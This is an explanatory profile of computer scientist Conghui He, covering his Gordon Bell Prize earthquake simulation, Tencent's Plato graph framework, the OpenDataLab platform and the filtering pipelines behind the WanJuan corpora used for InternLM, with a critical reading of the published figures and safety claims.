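# Conghui He: career, OpenDataLab and the training data behind InternLM

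## Education and early work in supercomputing and social-network analysis

Conghui He (何聪辉) is a computer scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that develops the InternLM family of language models. He leads the laboratory's OpenDataLab team, which runs an open platform for datasets and prepares training data for InternLM. OpenDataLab gives his title as Young Scientist and Project Investigator. A language model gets most of its knowledge from a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which developers first train it, before they tune it for particular uses. Developers measure a text corpus in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and large corpora contain trillions of them. Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive that has gathered web pages since 2008. Those pages contain menus, advertising, spam and many copies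 of the same text, and a model trained on them learns from all of it. Separating out the usable text requires judgement and, with trillions of tokens, engineering. Conghui He had an engineering background when he began this work, with a doctorate in supercomputing and about a year at the Chinese internet company Tencent.

### Education

Conghui He studied software engineering at Sun Yat-sen University from 2009 to 2013 and ranked second among 108 students, according to a CV dated March 2024. In 2013 Conghui He led the team that came first of 54 in the IEEE-IBM Smarter Planet Challenge, a student competition.

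Conghui He then did a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua University from 2013 to 2018, advised by Haohuan Fu, whose High Performance Geo-Computing group writes earth-science programs for supercomputers. Conghui He's first papers as lead author, published in 2015, dealt with seismic imaging. One of them was on full wave inversion, in which a program starts with an estimate of the rock structure underground, simulates the waves that such rock would send back, compares them with a recording and corrects the estimate. Each correction needs another simulation, so the method takes a great deal of computing time.

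During the doctorate, Conghui He visited Stanford in 2016, working under Robert Clapp, and Imperial College London in 2016 and 2017, working under Wayne Luk. At Stanford, Conghui He developed a less compute-intensive approximation of how rock absorbs the energy of a passing wave, and adapted imaging software to clusters that mix ordinary processors with graphics chips. At Imperial, Conghui He designed circuits for Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several bell curves, and for financial trading systems, where delays of nanoseconds matter.

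Conghui He was a research intern at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi from 2015 to 2017 and did the main doctoral work there. The thesis was about running seismic simulations on the center's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer.

### The earthquake simulation

TaihuLight became the world's top-ranked supercomputer in June 2016. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao et al., 2016) describes a machine with 40,960 processors of 260 cores each, or about 10.6 million cores in total. Haohuan Fu's team used it to simulate the earthquake that devastated the Chinese city of Tangshan on July 28, 1976.

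A simulation of this kind divides the ground into a three-dimensional grid and stores how fast the ground is moving and what stresses act on it at each point. It advances time by a small fraction of a second, updates each point from the values at its neighbours, and repeats this until the waves have crossed the region. The Tangshan simulation was nonlinear, meaning that it allowed the ground to deform permanently under strong shaking. The region measured 320 by 312 kilometres and was 40 kilometres deep, according to *精确模拟唐山大地震，中国科学家斩获超算“戈登·贝尔”奖* (2017), a news item in the journal *Geology in China*. With a point every 8 metres, that is 40,000 × 39,000 × 5,000, or 7.8 trillion points.

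The simulation covered shaking of up to 18 hertz, or 18 back-and-forth movements a second. That limit depends on the 8-metre grid spacing, because a grid can represent a wave only if several points fall within each wavelength, and faster shaking means shorter waves. In ground where waves travel at 1,000 metres a second, an 18-hertz wave is about 56 metres long and spans seven grid points. Doubling the frequency requires halving the spacing, which gives eight times as many points, and halving the time step, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Tsinghua University explained in its announcement, *2017 ACM Gordon Bell Prize awarded to Chinese team led by Tsinghua*, that earlier simulations of violent earthquakes had stopped at lower frequencies because of the memory and time required. The university hoped that such simulations might inform building standards in earthquake zones.

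Memory was a bigger obstacle than arithmetic on TaihuLight. Each processor can perform 3.06 trillion operations a second but can fetch only 136.51 gigabytes a second from its main memory, which is about 22 operations for every byte, or 90 for every 32-bit number. Updating a grid point takes far fewer operations than that for each number fetched, so without special measures the cores are mostly idle. Yang and Fu (2018), in *Application software beyond exascale*, call this a "memory wall" and put the machine's ratio of bytes to operations at five to ten times below that of other leading systems. Memory capacity was also tight. The whole machine has 1,310.72 terabytes, or 168 bytes for each of 7.8 trillion points, which is enough for 42 numbers of 32 bits. Velocity and stress take nine of these, and the program also needs room for the properties of the rock, the terms for permanent deformation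 and temporary data.

Fu, Conghui He and colleagues (2017), in *18.9-Pflops nonlinear earthquake simulation on Sunway TaihuLight*, first reduced fetching from main memory. Each computing core has 64 kilobytes of fast local memory, which the programmer must manage by hand. The team cut the grid into blocks that fit, using a mathematical model to choose their dimensions. To update points at a block's edge, a core needs values from just outside it, which the cores passed directly to one another. The team also merged arrays that the program reads together, so that one long transfer could replace several short ones.

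The program also compressed data as it ran. It kept 16 of the 32 bits of each value in main memory, expanded the value when a core fetched it, and packed the result again on the way back. This doubled the largest problem that the machine could handle. It also cut the traffic between memory and cores, but performance rose by only 24%, presumably because packing and unpacking took time. In a passage that Tsinghua University quoted, the team called the resulting loss of accuracy acceptable. It conceded that it had largely customised the scheme for this application and this machine, but expected the idea to work elsewhere.

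The finished program sustained 18.9 petaflops, or 18.9 quadrillion operations a second. Yang and Fu give the machine's theoretical peak as 125.436 petaflops, so the efficiency was

18.9 / 125.436 ≈ 0.151,

or about 15%. TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on Linpack, the test behind the world ranking, but Linpack uses each number many times once it is in the processor, and a wave simulation cannot. Similar earthquake software on Titan, an American supercomputer, is a better comparison. It reached 11.8% of peak, even though Titan had five times as much memory bandwidth for each unit of computing power.

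An earlier abstract of the same work, *15-Pflops Nonlinear Earthquake Simulation on Sunway TaihuLight*, reported just over 15 petaflops, or 12.2% of peak, with a 25-metre grid and shaking of up to 10 hertz. It listed no compression among the methods. Performance later rose 26%, to 18.9 petaflops, and the 24% gain from compression could account for nearly all of that. The grid changed more than the speed, since covering the same volume at 8-metre spacing takes about thirty times as many points as at 25 metres.

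The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the work its 2017 Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for applications of supercomputing, which twelve people shared. Haohuan Fu was the first author. Conghui He was the second, and one of four corresponding authors, with Fu, Wei Xue and Xiaofei Chen. In the CV, Conghui He claims the memory optimisations, including the compression technique, as work from the Wuxi internship. Being second author is consistent with a large share of the work, though Yang and Fu credit the same innovations to the whole team. The team developed its program from two existing earthquake codes, AWP-ODC and CG-FDM, and redesigned their central calculations for the Sunway processor.

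### Plato at WeChat

Conghui He joined Tencent in 2018 as a senior researcher in the group behind WeChat, the company's messaging app. WeChat's data formed a social graph, a network in which the nodes are people and things such as the accounts they follow, and the edges are the relationships between them. The graph had billions of nodes and hundreds of billions of edges.

The size of such a graph matters in standard calculations like PageRank, which scores each node by the scores of the nodes that link to it. The program gives every node the same starting score, sends the scores along the edges, adds up what arrives at each node, and repeats until the scores settle. Each round processes every edge. At four bytes for each end of an edge, 100 billion edges take up 800 gigabytes, not counting the scores. Engineers therefore spread the graph over many servers, and a good part of the running time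 goes into sending messages between them.

A popular tool for this was GraphX, the graph library of Apache Spark, a general system for processing data on clusters. GraphX stores a graph as two distributed tables, one of nodes and one of edges. In each round it joins the tables, groups the resulting messages by destination and builds a new table of nodes. This makes it convenient to combine graph calculations with other Spark jobs, but the joins send a lot of data across the network, and general-purpose tables use much more memory than a bare list of edges. The WeChat Backend Team wrote in its introduction to *Plato*, the replacement, that existing frameworks could not process over a billion nodes within Tencent's limits on time and hardware.

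Plato has an engine that adapts to how much of the graph is active. In designs of this type, when only a few nodes have something new to pass on, those nodes send it along their edges. When most nodes do, it takes less work for every node to collect from its neighbours. In the notes that accompany the code, Li, Conghui He and colleagues say this engine draws heavily on Gemini, a 2016 graph system by Xiaowei Zhu and colleagues that is unrelated to Google's models of the same name. They built another part of Plato on a system called KnightKing. That part takes random walks through the graph, turning the connections around a person into sequences that a machine-learning program can learn from, much as it would from sentences.

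Tencent open-sourced Plato in November 2019. Coverage at the time, such as Synced's *Tencent Open-Sources High-Performance Graph Computing Framework ‘Plato’* (2019), reported a larger improvement over GraphX than Conghui He later did.

| Source | Speed compared with GraphX | Memory compared with GraphX |
|---|---|---|
| Conghui He's CV | about 10 times faster | 70% to 90% less |
| Synced | at least 10 times faster | 16 to 116 times less (94% to 99%) |
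| WeChat Backend Team | 10 to 100 times faster in benchmarks | 10 to 100 times less |

A saving of 70% to 90% means that Plato used between a third and a tenth of the memory, so even the top of the CV's range falls short of the smallest saving in Synced's report. The figures may come from different workloads. All of them trace back to Tencent or to Conghui He, so they are best read as the developers' own measurements, as is the claim that Plato cut processing times from days to minutes. A job that drops from one day to ten minutes runs 144 times faster. That is more than the benchmarks against GraphX show, so the comparison was probably with whatever Tencent had been running before, on particular jobs. Plato also needed only about ten servers for work that had taken hundreds.

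"Finding Mutual X at WeChat-Scale Social Network in Ten Minutes", a 2019 conference paper by Conghui He, as first author, and four other Plato developers, probably describes one such job. The "X" presumably stands for something two users have in common, such as friends. The task is difficult because there are so many pairs of users. Someone with 500 contacts is a mutual friend for 124,750 pairs, and the program must handle a billion users.

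Conghui He claims in the CV to have initiated Plato, while Tencent Cloud Developer's *Tencent Announces Open‑Source High‑Performance Graph Computing Framework Plato* names Yu Donghai as the team's leader. These can both be true, since one person may start a project and another run it. The code lists its eleven authors alphabetically, so the list doesn't show who started or led the project. Tencent gave Plato the gold prize of its 2019 Technology Breakthrough Award, its highest technical honour. According to OpenDataLab, 50 teams competed.

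### The link to training data

Conghui He treats this education and early work as preparation for the later work. Conghui He opens the CV by grouping the doctorate and the industrial jobs under one theme, "handling large-scale computational problems with large-volume datasets", through systematic tuning and software tools. The claim is strongest for the mechanics of computation, because an earthquake grid, a social graph and a pretraining corpus are all too big for one machine's memory, and moving the data can take longer than the calculation.

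Deduplication, the removal of documents that repeat or nearly repeat others in a corpus, is a good example. Comparing every pair among a billion documents would take about 500 quadrillion comparisons, most of them between documents on different machines. Engineers usually reduce each document to a short fingerprint and compare those instead, which introduces some errors but moves far less data between machines. The team in Wuxi had made a similar trade-off when it stored half the bits of each number. In 2018, while Conghui He was moving to Tencent, the earthquake work led Yang and Fu to expect that programmers would spend less of their effort on computation and more on the flow of data, partly because of deep learning.

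The parallel is weaker where filtering requires judging content. Someone building a corpus must decide whether each page is worth keeping, and a seismic program involves no such decision about its numbers. Conghui He had some experience with machine learning by then, as a co-author of swCaffe (2018), a framework for training neural networks on TaihuLight. Conghui He began working on training data itself after moving to the AI company SenseTime in 2019.

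## The posts at SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the OpenDataLab team

SenseTime became known for computer vision, AI that deals with images and video. Vision models learned mostly from pictures that people had labelled, for instance by drawing a box around every car in a street scene, so a company with many models needed a lot of labelling. Conghui He joined SenseTime in 2019 and by March 2024 was a senior director leading more than 70 engineers, according to Conghui He's CV. In 2021 Conghui He also became a Young Scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory under a joint appointment, and held both posts for more than two years.

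### Training data at SenseTime

Conghui He's group at SenseTime built a platform for gathering, labelling and analysing datasets. Labelling is usually the expensive part, because a person has to spend time on every picture. The group developed more than 20 tools that partly automated it, for over 200 kinds of task. With tools like these, a model typically proposes a label and a person corrects it. Conghui He says the tools made labelling 30% to 400% more efficient.

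Conghui He co-authored two papers in these years on labelling data. FLAVA (2020) is a method for labelling lidar scans, the clouds of points that a self-driving car's laser scanner records. "Influence Selection for Active Learning" (2021) is about choosing which pictures to label. In active learning, a program searches unlabelled examples for those that would help the model most, and people label only these.

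In the CV, Conghui He credits the platform with more than 100,000 datasets, contributions to 70,000 models, and savings of up to 50 million yuan. On the homepage, *About Me*, as of April 2026, Conghui He claimed that the team's "data factories" had powered over 100,000 commercial models. The platform may have grown between the two accounts, or the number of datasets may have been misreported as the number of models.

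The group also built a system to prepare text for training language models. It converted material from many sources, languages and file formats into a standard form, cleaned it, and removed duplicates on many machines in parallel. Conghui He reports that the system extracted trillions of tokens from over 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of raw data. In 2023 the team won SenseTime's highest award, for which 100 teams competed, according to OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers*. In 2021 it had been one of ten teams, out of 200, to win a lesser company prize.

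The end date of Conghui He's SenseTime post is not public. Conghui He listed the post as current in March 2024 and gave a SenseTime email address. A July 2024 paper on OpenDataLab gives only Shanghai AI Laboratory's name and email address, but this is weak evidence that the post had ended, since the paper was about the laboratory's own platform. By April 2026 Conghui He was writing about SenseTime in the past tense.

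### How the OpenDataLab platform works

The laboratory announced OpenDataLab at the 2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. OpenDataLab's GitCode page describes it as a core project of OpenXLab, the laboratory's wider open-source programme. Conghui He says he has been the platform's architect from the start, and he gave tutorials on it at two major computer vision conferences in 2023.

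The platform is a library of other people's datasets as well as the team's own. Without such a library, a researcher combining several public datasets has to find each one, check whether its licence allows the intended use, download it and write code to read it. *OpenDataLab* (Conghui He, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains how the platform handles these steps.

The datasets come from academic publications, other public platforms and users who upload their own. Automated programs collect, process and upload much of the material. For each dataset, the platform lists the original source, publisher, related papers and licence. It also explains the terms of common licences, such as crediting the creator or avoiding commercial use. A company needs to know these terms before it trains a product on the data.

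Users can search by keyword and filter by data type, label type, task or topic. For many image datasets, the platform can show samples with the labels drawn on them, so users can judge a dataset before downloading what may be terabytes of data. They can download datasets through a web browser, the command line or a Python program, and hosting is free.

The differences in format are harder to deal with. Conghui He and colleagues give the example of PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2017, two standard collections of photographs for training a program to find objects. VOC has one label file for each photograph and records a box by two opposite corners. COCO puts the labels for many photographs in one file and records a corner, a width and a height. The same box could be (10, 20, 110, 70) in VOC and (10, 20, 100, 50) in COCO. A program that mixes them up may run without an error message and learn from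 boxes in the wrong places.

The team's solution is the Data Set Description Language (DSDL), a common format for describing datasets. A DSDL description might specify that each sample is an image with a list of boxes and the name of the object in each. A separate component, the Object Locator, records where the files are, so the same description works for images on a laptop, on a cluster or in the cloud. Another program turns the description into Python objects. Once both collections are in DSDL, a user can join them with a few lines of code and train on the result.

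By July 2024 the team had standardised just over 100 datasets in this way. The platform held more than 6,500, so DSDL covered less than 2% of them, although the team had chosen widely used ones. Users still had to handle the formats of the rest themselves.

The team also offers two free labelling tools. LabelU is for images, audio and video. LabelLLM is for conversations, and lets people classify a dialogue or rank several replies to the same question. Developers use such rankings to tune a language model after pretraining so that it gives more of the answers people prefer.

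Conghui He and colleagues claim that OpenDataLab and its tools can make data preparation 30% more efficient, but they report no experiment to support this figure. They also compared OpenDataLab with five other platforms and criticised Hugging Face, the best-known of them, for offering little besides text. That was unfair by 2024, when Hugging Face had many image and audio datasets. Their criticism of its formats was fairer, because Hugging Face did not unify them across different kinds of data.

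According to Conghui He's CV, the China Large Model Corpus Alliance designated OpenDataLab as its official open-source data platform. He gives no date and doesn't explain how the alliance chose, so it is hard to tell whether the platform beat competitors or was the obvious candidate.

### The published figures

The team and Conghui He have published several sets of figures for the platform, and these don't always agree.

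| Source and date | Datasets | Total size | Users | Retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conghui He's CV, March 2024 | over 6,600 | not given | 40,000 developers | 40 million in one place, nearly 20 million in another |
| Conghui He and colleagues, July 2024 | over 6,500 | over 80 terabytes | not given | not given |
| *Faculty & Researchers*, March 2026 | over 7,700 | 210 terabytes | over 140,000 registered users | 50 million |
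| *About Me*, April 2026 | over 7,000 | not given | over 300,000 developers | over 40 million |

The CV gives two retrieval figures for the same platform and the same 40,000 developers, probably because Conghui He updated one and forgot the other. The homepage gives 300,000 developers, more than twice the 140,000 registered users that OpenDataLab reported a month earlier. The team page gives 300,000 as the number of users of MinerU, the team's tool for converting documents into text, and Conghui He also uses the number for MinerU elsewhere on the homepage. It most likely refers to the tool, so 140,000 is the better figure for the platform.

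If the totals are right, the platform gained about 1,200 datasets and 130 terabytes between July 2024 and March 2026. That is roughly 108 gigabytes for each new dataset, compared with an average of about 12 gigabytes in 2024. Either the newer datasets are much larger or some of the older ones have expanded.

Registered users include people who signed up once and never came back. Neither Conghui He nor the team defines a retrieval, which could be a search, a page view or a request from a program, and one script can make thousands of requests. Downloads are a better sign of use. OpenDataLab counted over 4 million by March 2026, or about 29 for each registered user, but if each file counts separately, a single dataset may account for many. None of these numbers measures how often people trained models on the data or whether the data improved those models.

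In 2024 the team reported over 6 billion images among the platform's 80 terabytes, but many of them are probably not stored on the platform. Even if images took up all of that space, they would average only about 13 kilobytes each, which is very little for a photograph. One of the platform's datasets, LAION-5B, consists of captions and web addresses for more than 5 billion images, and users download the pictures from the original sites.

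### The present role

Conghui He still held the laboratory post in March 2026, according to the team page. The OpenDataLab team is also a department of the laboratory, called the Data Platform Center, according to OpenDataLab's team overview. In March 2024 he led more than 30 researchers and engineers who collected, cleaned and balanced the training data for InternLM. The responsibility now extends to InternVL, the laboratory's family of vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

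Conghui He writes on the homepage that the pipeline for the two families has reduced 100 petabytes of raw data to 70 trillion tokens. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so as plain text this would come to

70 trillion × 4 bytes = 280 terabytes,

or about 0.3% of the raw data. It doesn't follow that the team rejected 99.7% of the text it found. Raw web pages consist largely of code, and if the 100 petabytes include images, video or scans, these take up far more space than any words that come out of them. The 70 trillion tokens are also the output of the pipeline as a whole, and no single model need have trained on all of them.

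The team has recently turned towards scientific data. As of April 2026, it presents a plan called Sciverse on OpenDataLab's GitHub page. The first layer is a structured base of scientific knowledge, the second links text, images and other data that refer to the same thing, and the third is meant to capture the reasoning that leads to a discovery. In February 2026 the laboratory also released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. About 22 billion of them are used for any one problem, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

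Conghui He also recruits doctoral students, whom the laboratory trains jointly with universities. The team page listed 15 in March 2026, including eight from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and three from the University of Science and Technology of China. Six of the 15 were due to start in September 2026. The list covers the whole team, so he may supervise far fewer of them himself.

Conghui He received two honours for young researchers in 2025. One was the WAIC Yunfan Award, in the "Brilliant Star" category. Conghui He's homepage gives the number of recipients as 11 in one place and 10 in another. Nanjing University's *NJU faculty members Long Xiaoxiao and Fu Zhaoyou receive "Rising Stars" prizes* (2025) notes that the award dates from 2020 and that Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of its organisers. Because the laboratory employs Conghui He, the award is weaker evidence of outside recognition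 than the Gordon Bell Prize. The other honour, which Conghui He announced in December 2025, was a place in Shanghai's programme for 35 scientists under 35.

### The main collaborators

Dahua Lin is the senior scientist most closely connected with the platform, and the corresponding author of the 2024 paper on it. Lin started OpenMMLab, a widely used collection of computer vision software, in 2018 and later led OpenXLab, according to a University of Hong Kong biography. Lin and Conghui He worked together on FLAVA, the lidar paper, in 2020. Yu Qiao, another senior scientist at the laboratory, has worked with Conghui He on several model projects. All three contributed to a 2021 paper on Intern, a general vision model that shares its name with the laboratory's later models.

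Bin Wang leads the team's work on MinerU's algorithms. Lijun Wu, who came from ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia, works on post-training data, the examples that developers use to tune a model after pretraining. One of Wu's projects, OpenDataArena, compares such datasets by their value for training. Wu also lists a win in the 2013 IEEE-IBM Smarter Planet Challenge, so Wu was presumably on the student team that Conghui He led.

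Two of the collaborators are academics who consult for the laboratory. Wentao Zhang, of Peking University, develops DataFlow, a system that uses language models to prepare and assess training data. Weijia Li, of Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, works on remote sensing, the study of the earth from satellite and aerial images. Li studied at the same two universities as Conghui He, and they have published together since 2017. One of their first joint papers was on detecting tree crowns with custom circuits, and later ones were on reconstructing buildings in three dimensions from a single overhead image.

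Jiantao Qiu leads much of the work on web pages. Qiu previously designed circuits for running neural networks efficiently and, like Conghui He, moved to training data from hardware. Qiu is first author on the paper about WanJuan-CC, an English corpus the team filtered from Common Crawl.

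## The WanJuan corpora and how they were filtered

In August 2023 the OpenDataLab team released WanJuan 1.0, a large open pretraining corpus whose name means "ten thousand volumes". Conghui He was first author of the accompanying paper. The team released the corpus because developers of leading models kept the details of their training data confidential, which left outside researchers with little to build on.

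### WanJuan 1.0

*WanJuan* (Conghui He, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of just over 2 terabytes in three parts. The first is 624 million text documents, which take up about 1 terabyte. The second is more than 22 million documents that mix text and images, and the third is about 1,000 videos from two state broadcasters, China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group.

Most of the text comes from web pages in English and Chinese. The rest is Chinese and includes laws, news, exam questions, patents and textbooks. The team's table gives each source a "weight", which is easy to misread. English web text has a weight of 61.4%, but this is its share of documents:

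383 million / 624 million ≈ 61.4%

434.7 GB / 1,019.7 GB ≈ 42.6%

More than half of the text in WanJuan is Chinese when measured by size. The share is different when measured by number of documents, because documents vary so much in length. An English web page averages about 1.1 kilobytes, or perhaps 200 words, while a Chinese patent averages 17 kilobytes. Size is an imperfect measure too, since a Chinese character usually takes up three bytes and an English letter one.

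The documents that combine text and images come from Wikipedia, Chinese news media and articles by independent online authors. The team kept 55% of the independent authors' articles, dropping any with more than 15 images or fewer than two characters of text per image. The corpus links to the images instead of including them. The team considered the broadcasters' footage good enough already, so it concentrated its cleaning on the other two parts of the corpus.

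To filter the text for safety, the team trained separate FastText classifiers for Chinese and English to detect pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and other toxic themes. FastText averages numerical representations of the words in a document and classifies the document by the result. It is fast enough to run on hundreds of millions of documents, but it mostly ignores word order and context, so it can score a news report about a killing much like a threat to kill.

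### The WanJuan-CC pipeline

The team's next corpus, WanJuan-CC, followed in February 2024. It draws on 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, going back to 2013. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports a starting set of about 68 billion English documents and the share each stage removed. The later document counts in this table are calculated from those shares.

| Stage | Removed | Documents left | Tokens left |
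|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | – | 68 billion | not given |
| Heuristic rules | 37.8% | about 42 billion | not given |
| Deduplication | 90.2% | about 4.1 billion | not given |
| Safety filtering | 14.3% | about 3.6 billion | 2.22 trillion |
| Quality filtering | about 50% | about 1.8 billion | 1.0 trillion |

The team published 100 billion tokens, a tenth of the final corpus.

Text extraction separates the article on a web page from the code, menus and advertising around it. The team used Trafilatura, a free tool that identifies the article from the page's structure and text density. They used another program to identify the language and kept only English text.

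The heuristic rules check only surface features of the text. They discard documents with too few letters, too little punctuation, too many line breaks or implausibly long words, because such documents are usually fragments of code, lists or failed extractions.

Deduplication removed far more than any other stage. The team used MinHash, which starts by listing every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity of two documents, J, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two. A 100-word text has 96 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, and J is about 0.90.

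MinHash reduces each document to a fingerprint by running every sequence through a hash function, which turns it into an effectively random number, and keeping only the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J. The team repeated this with 128 hash functions, and the share of matching numbers estimates J. At a similarity of 0.7, the standard error is about four percentage points. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups documents whose numbers partly match, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair.

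Jin and colleagues don't give the similarity threshold they used to identify duplicates. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) used 0.7 with the same 128 functions. At that threshold, a copy of the 100-word text with four well-spaced words changed would not count as a duplicate.

Deduplication removed only about half the data in RefinedWeb, an open corpus from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. RefinedWeb drew on about as many snapshots as Jin and colleagues' corpus, so repeated crawling of the same pages can't explain the difference. Jin and colleagues attribute it to their stricter procedure. They kept the newest copy of each document, which is one reason recent years supply more of their final corpus.

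Quality filtering came last. Annotators marked sample documents as advertising or not, and rated others for consistency, noise, information and grammar. The team trained two classifiers on these judgements, scored all the remaining documents and selected the best trillion tokens.

### The safety filters

Safety filtering in WanJuan-CC has four layers, and the team discarded documents that any of them caught.

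The first is a list of about 13 million blocked domains. It takes little compute and blocks whole sites at once, but it misses harmful pages on ordinary sites. The second is a list of 36,289 blocked words. Many words are harmful in one context and medical or literary in another, so the team left out those that would have caused too much harmless text to be deleted. This made the list conservative, so the team added two classifiers to catch harmful text it missed.

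Both classifiers use BERT, a Google language model that interprets each word using the words around it. BERT is slower than FastText but better suited to distinguishing a threat from a report of one. For toxicity, the team trained BERT on the Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of online comments from a Kaggle competition. People had labelled the comments for six problems, including threats, insults and identity-based hate, and the team merged these into one category, "toxic". For pornography, the team took 100,000 pages from known pornographic sites and 100,000 from elsewhere, checked the labels with an automated service, and kept 60,000.

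Lastly, the team masked personal information in the remaining documents by searching for patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers, passport numbers, bank accounts and the like, and replacing each match with a placeholder. Pattern matching works well for email addresses, which have a fixed form, but less well for street addresses, which can take many forms. It also leaves a person's name in place next to a description of their illness.

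When the paper came out, Jin and colleagues could claim that no other public corpus covered toxicity, pornography and personal information together. They promised to report how well the two classifiers performed but gave no accuracy figures for either.

### The tests of WanJuan-CC

The team instead tested the finished corpus. It scored 100,000 documents each from WanJuan-CC, RefinedWeb and another open corpus, RedPajama, using Perspective API, a Google service that rates text for toxicity and related problems. For each problem, it plotted the percentage of documents above every possible score and measured the area under the curve, which equals the average score as a percentage. WanJuan-CC averaged 3.45 for toxicity, against 4.02 for RedPajama and 4.48 for RefinedWeb. The gap was wider for sexually explicit content, at 1.28 against 2.19 and 2.42.

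WanJuan-CC had the lowest average on all seven measures, but an average over mostly harmless documents doesn't show how many very harmful ones are left. The test, which used Perspective API, also wasn't independent of the filters. Cai and colleagues say Perspective API labelled the training data for what appears to be the same pornography classifier, and the toxicity classifier was trained on comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective API. Text that passes these filters will therefore tend to score well on the test.

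The team also trained separate models from scratch on WanJuan-CC and RefinedWeb. It measured perplexity for models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts unseen text better. The WanJuan-CC model did slightly better on books (12.34 against 12.56), web text and Wikipedia, and clearly better on simple children's stories (5.78 against 6.15). The team also measured accuracy on six tests for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens.

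| Test | Task | RefinedWeb | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | predict a passage's last word | 58.65% | 62.22% |
| StoryCloze | choose a story's ending | 70.44% | 71.83% |
| SuperGLUE | mixed language tasks | 41.86% | 44.46% |
| HellaSwag | choose a plausible continuation | 60.71% | 58.12% |
| PIQA | everyday physical knowledge | 74.92% | 74.21% |
| WinoGrande | work out what a pronoun refers to | 55.33% | 57.54% |

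The average gain is 1.1 percentage points. The corpora differ in every stage of processing, so the result can't show which stage helped. The team also didn't train a model without the safety filters or check whether its models wrote less harmful text.

### Later open corpora

These results date from early 2024. Later that year, Hugging Face released FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, and models trained on it outperformed those trained on RefinedWeb. The OpenDataLab team released a successor to WanJuan-CC, AICC ("AI-ready Common Crawl"), in November 2025. It has 7.3 trillion tokens in many languages, 73 times as many as the published part of WanJuan-CC.

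Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, focused on text extraction, which earlier projects had mostly left to standard tools. One such tool, Trafilatura, often drops formulas and ruins the indentation of code. The team replaced it with a small language model that labels each block of a page as main content or not. Running the model on every page would take too much computing power, so they grouped pages built from the same template, ran the model on one page per group and turned its labels into rules for the rest. They estimated that only 0.4% of Common Crawl's pages would need the model.

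In the main test, the team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 62 billion tokens from each corpus. AICC averaged 50.8% across 13 benchmarks, FineWeb 49.6% and RefinedWeb 49.1%. The same pages extracted with Trafilatura, and otherwise processed identically, reached 49.7%, so better extraction added about one point. The team left out corpora that use a model to select for quality, such as DCLM, so the test doesn't establish AICC as the best open corpus. It also left out WanJuan-CC. For safety, the team filtered the corpora it built for these experiments only with lists of blocked addresses and words, without the classifiers used for WanJuan-CC.

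Results from small tests like these may not hold for large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) presents evidence that, with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to beat training on unfiltered Common Crawl. Sufficiently large models even benefited from documents with their words shuffled. These findings concern models' ability rather than their safety, but they weaken the case for discarding half of the remaining documents for low quality.

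### The link to InternLM

Conghui He, Jin and colleagues write that WanJuan 1.0 was used to train the first InternLM, but they don't give its share of the training data. For InternLM2, released in 2024, Cai and colleagues describe almost the same pipeline as the WanJuan-CC paper, including the same 13 million domains and 36,289 words. They don't name WanJuan in their account of the text data, but they list 3.61 billion English web pages totalling 9.13 terabytes, close to the roughly 3.6 billion documents and 9.71 terabytes that WanJuan-CC had after safety filtering. The two datasets are probably versions of the same collection.

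English web pages made up 67.5% of InternLM2's text by size, and Chinese ones another 19%. The rest came from books and technical literature such as papers and patents. The models trained on between 2.0 and 2.6 trillion tokens, including code, so the 100 billion published tokens of WanJuan-CC equal 4% or 5% of that total. Outsiders can see how the team filters its data and train small models on the published tokens, but they can't rebuild InternLM2 from them.

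Many people share credit for this work. The WanJuan-CC paper lists Zhenjiang Jin first, with Jiantao Qiu and Haijun Lv as co-first authors, and names four corresponding authors: Dahua Lin, Yu Qiao, Hang Yan and Conghui He. Conghui He's CV of March 2024 marks no other corresponding author, which is accurate for AICC, where Conghui He is the sole contact, but not for WanJuan-CC. The InternLM2 report lists about a hundred authors, mostly in alphabetical order, so Conghui He's position in the list doesn't show how large the contribution was.

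### How well the safety claims hold up

In the WanJuan 1.0 paper, Conghui He, Jin and colleagues make the broadest claim, that they ensured "value alignment", which they define as filtering out pornography, violence and bias. In AI, alignment usually means the much broader task of making a model's goals match human intentions. The paper supports only part of the claim. It describes classifiers for pornography and violence but none for bias, reports no error rates, and mentions manual verification without explaining what people checked. Bias is also hard to filter out document by document, because much of it lies in which people a corpus mentions and how often. For example, a thousand unobjectionable articles about male engineers can together give a biased picture of engineering.

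Filters can remove mentions of some groups more often than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl pages and counted which named people disappeared. One filter, a FastText classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments, the same data as WanJuan-CC's toxicity classifier, removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Across the filters that targeted harm, the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from the intended removal of pornography. In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for web text in general, because the sample deliberately favoured cases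 where automated systems disagreed. WanJuan-CC's classifier may behave differently, but its team published no breakdown by group.

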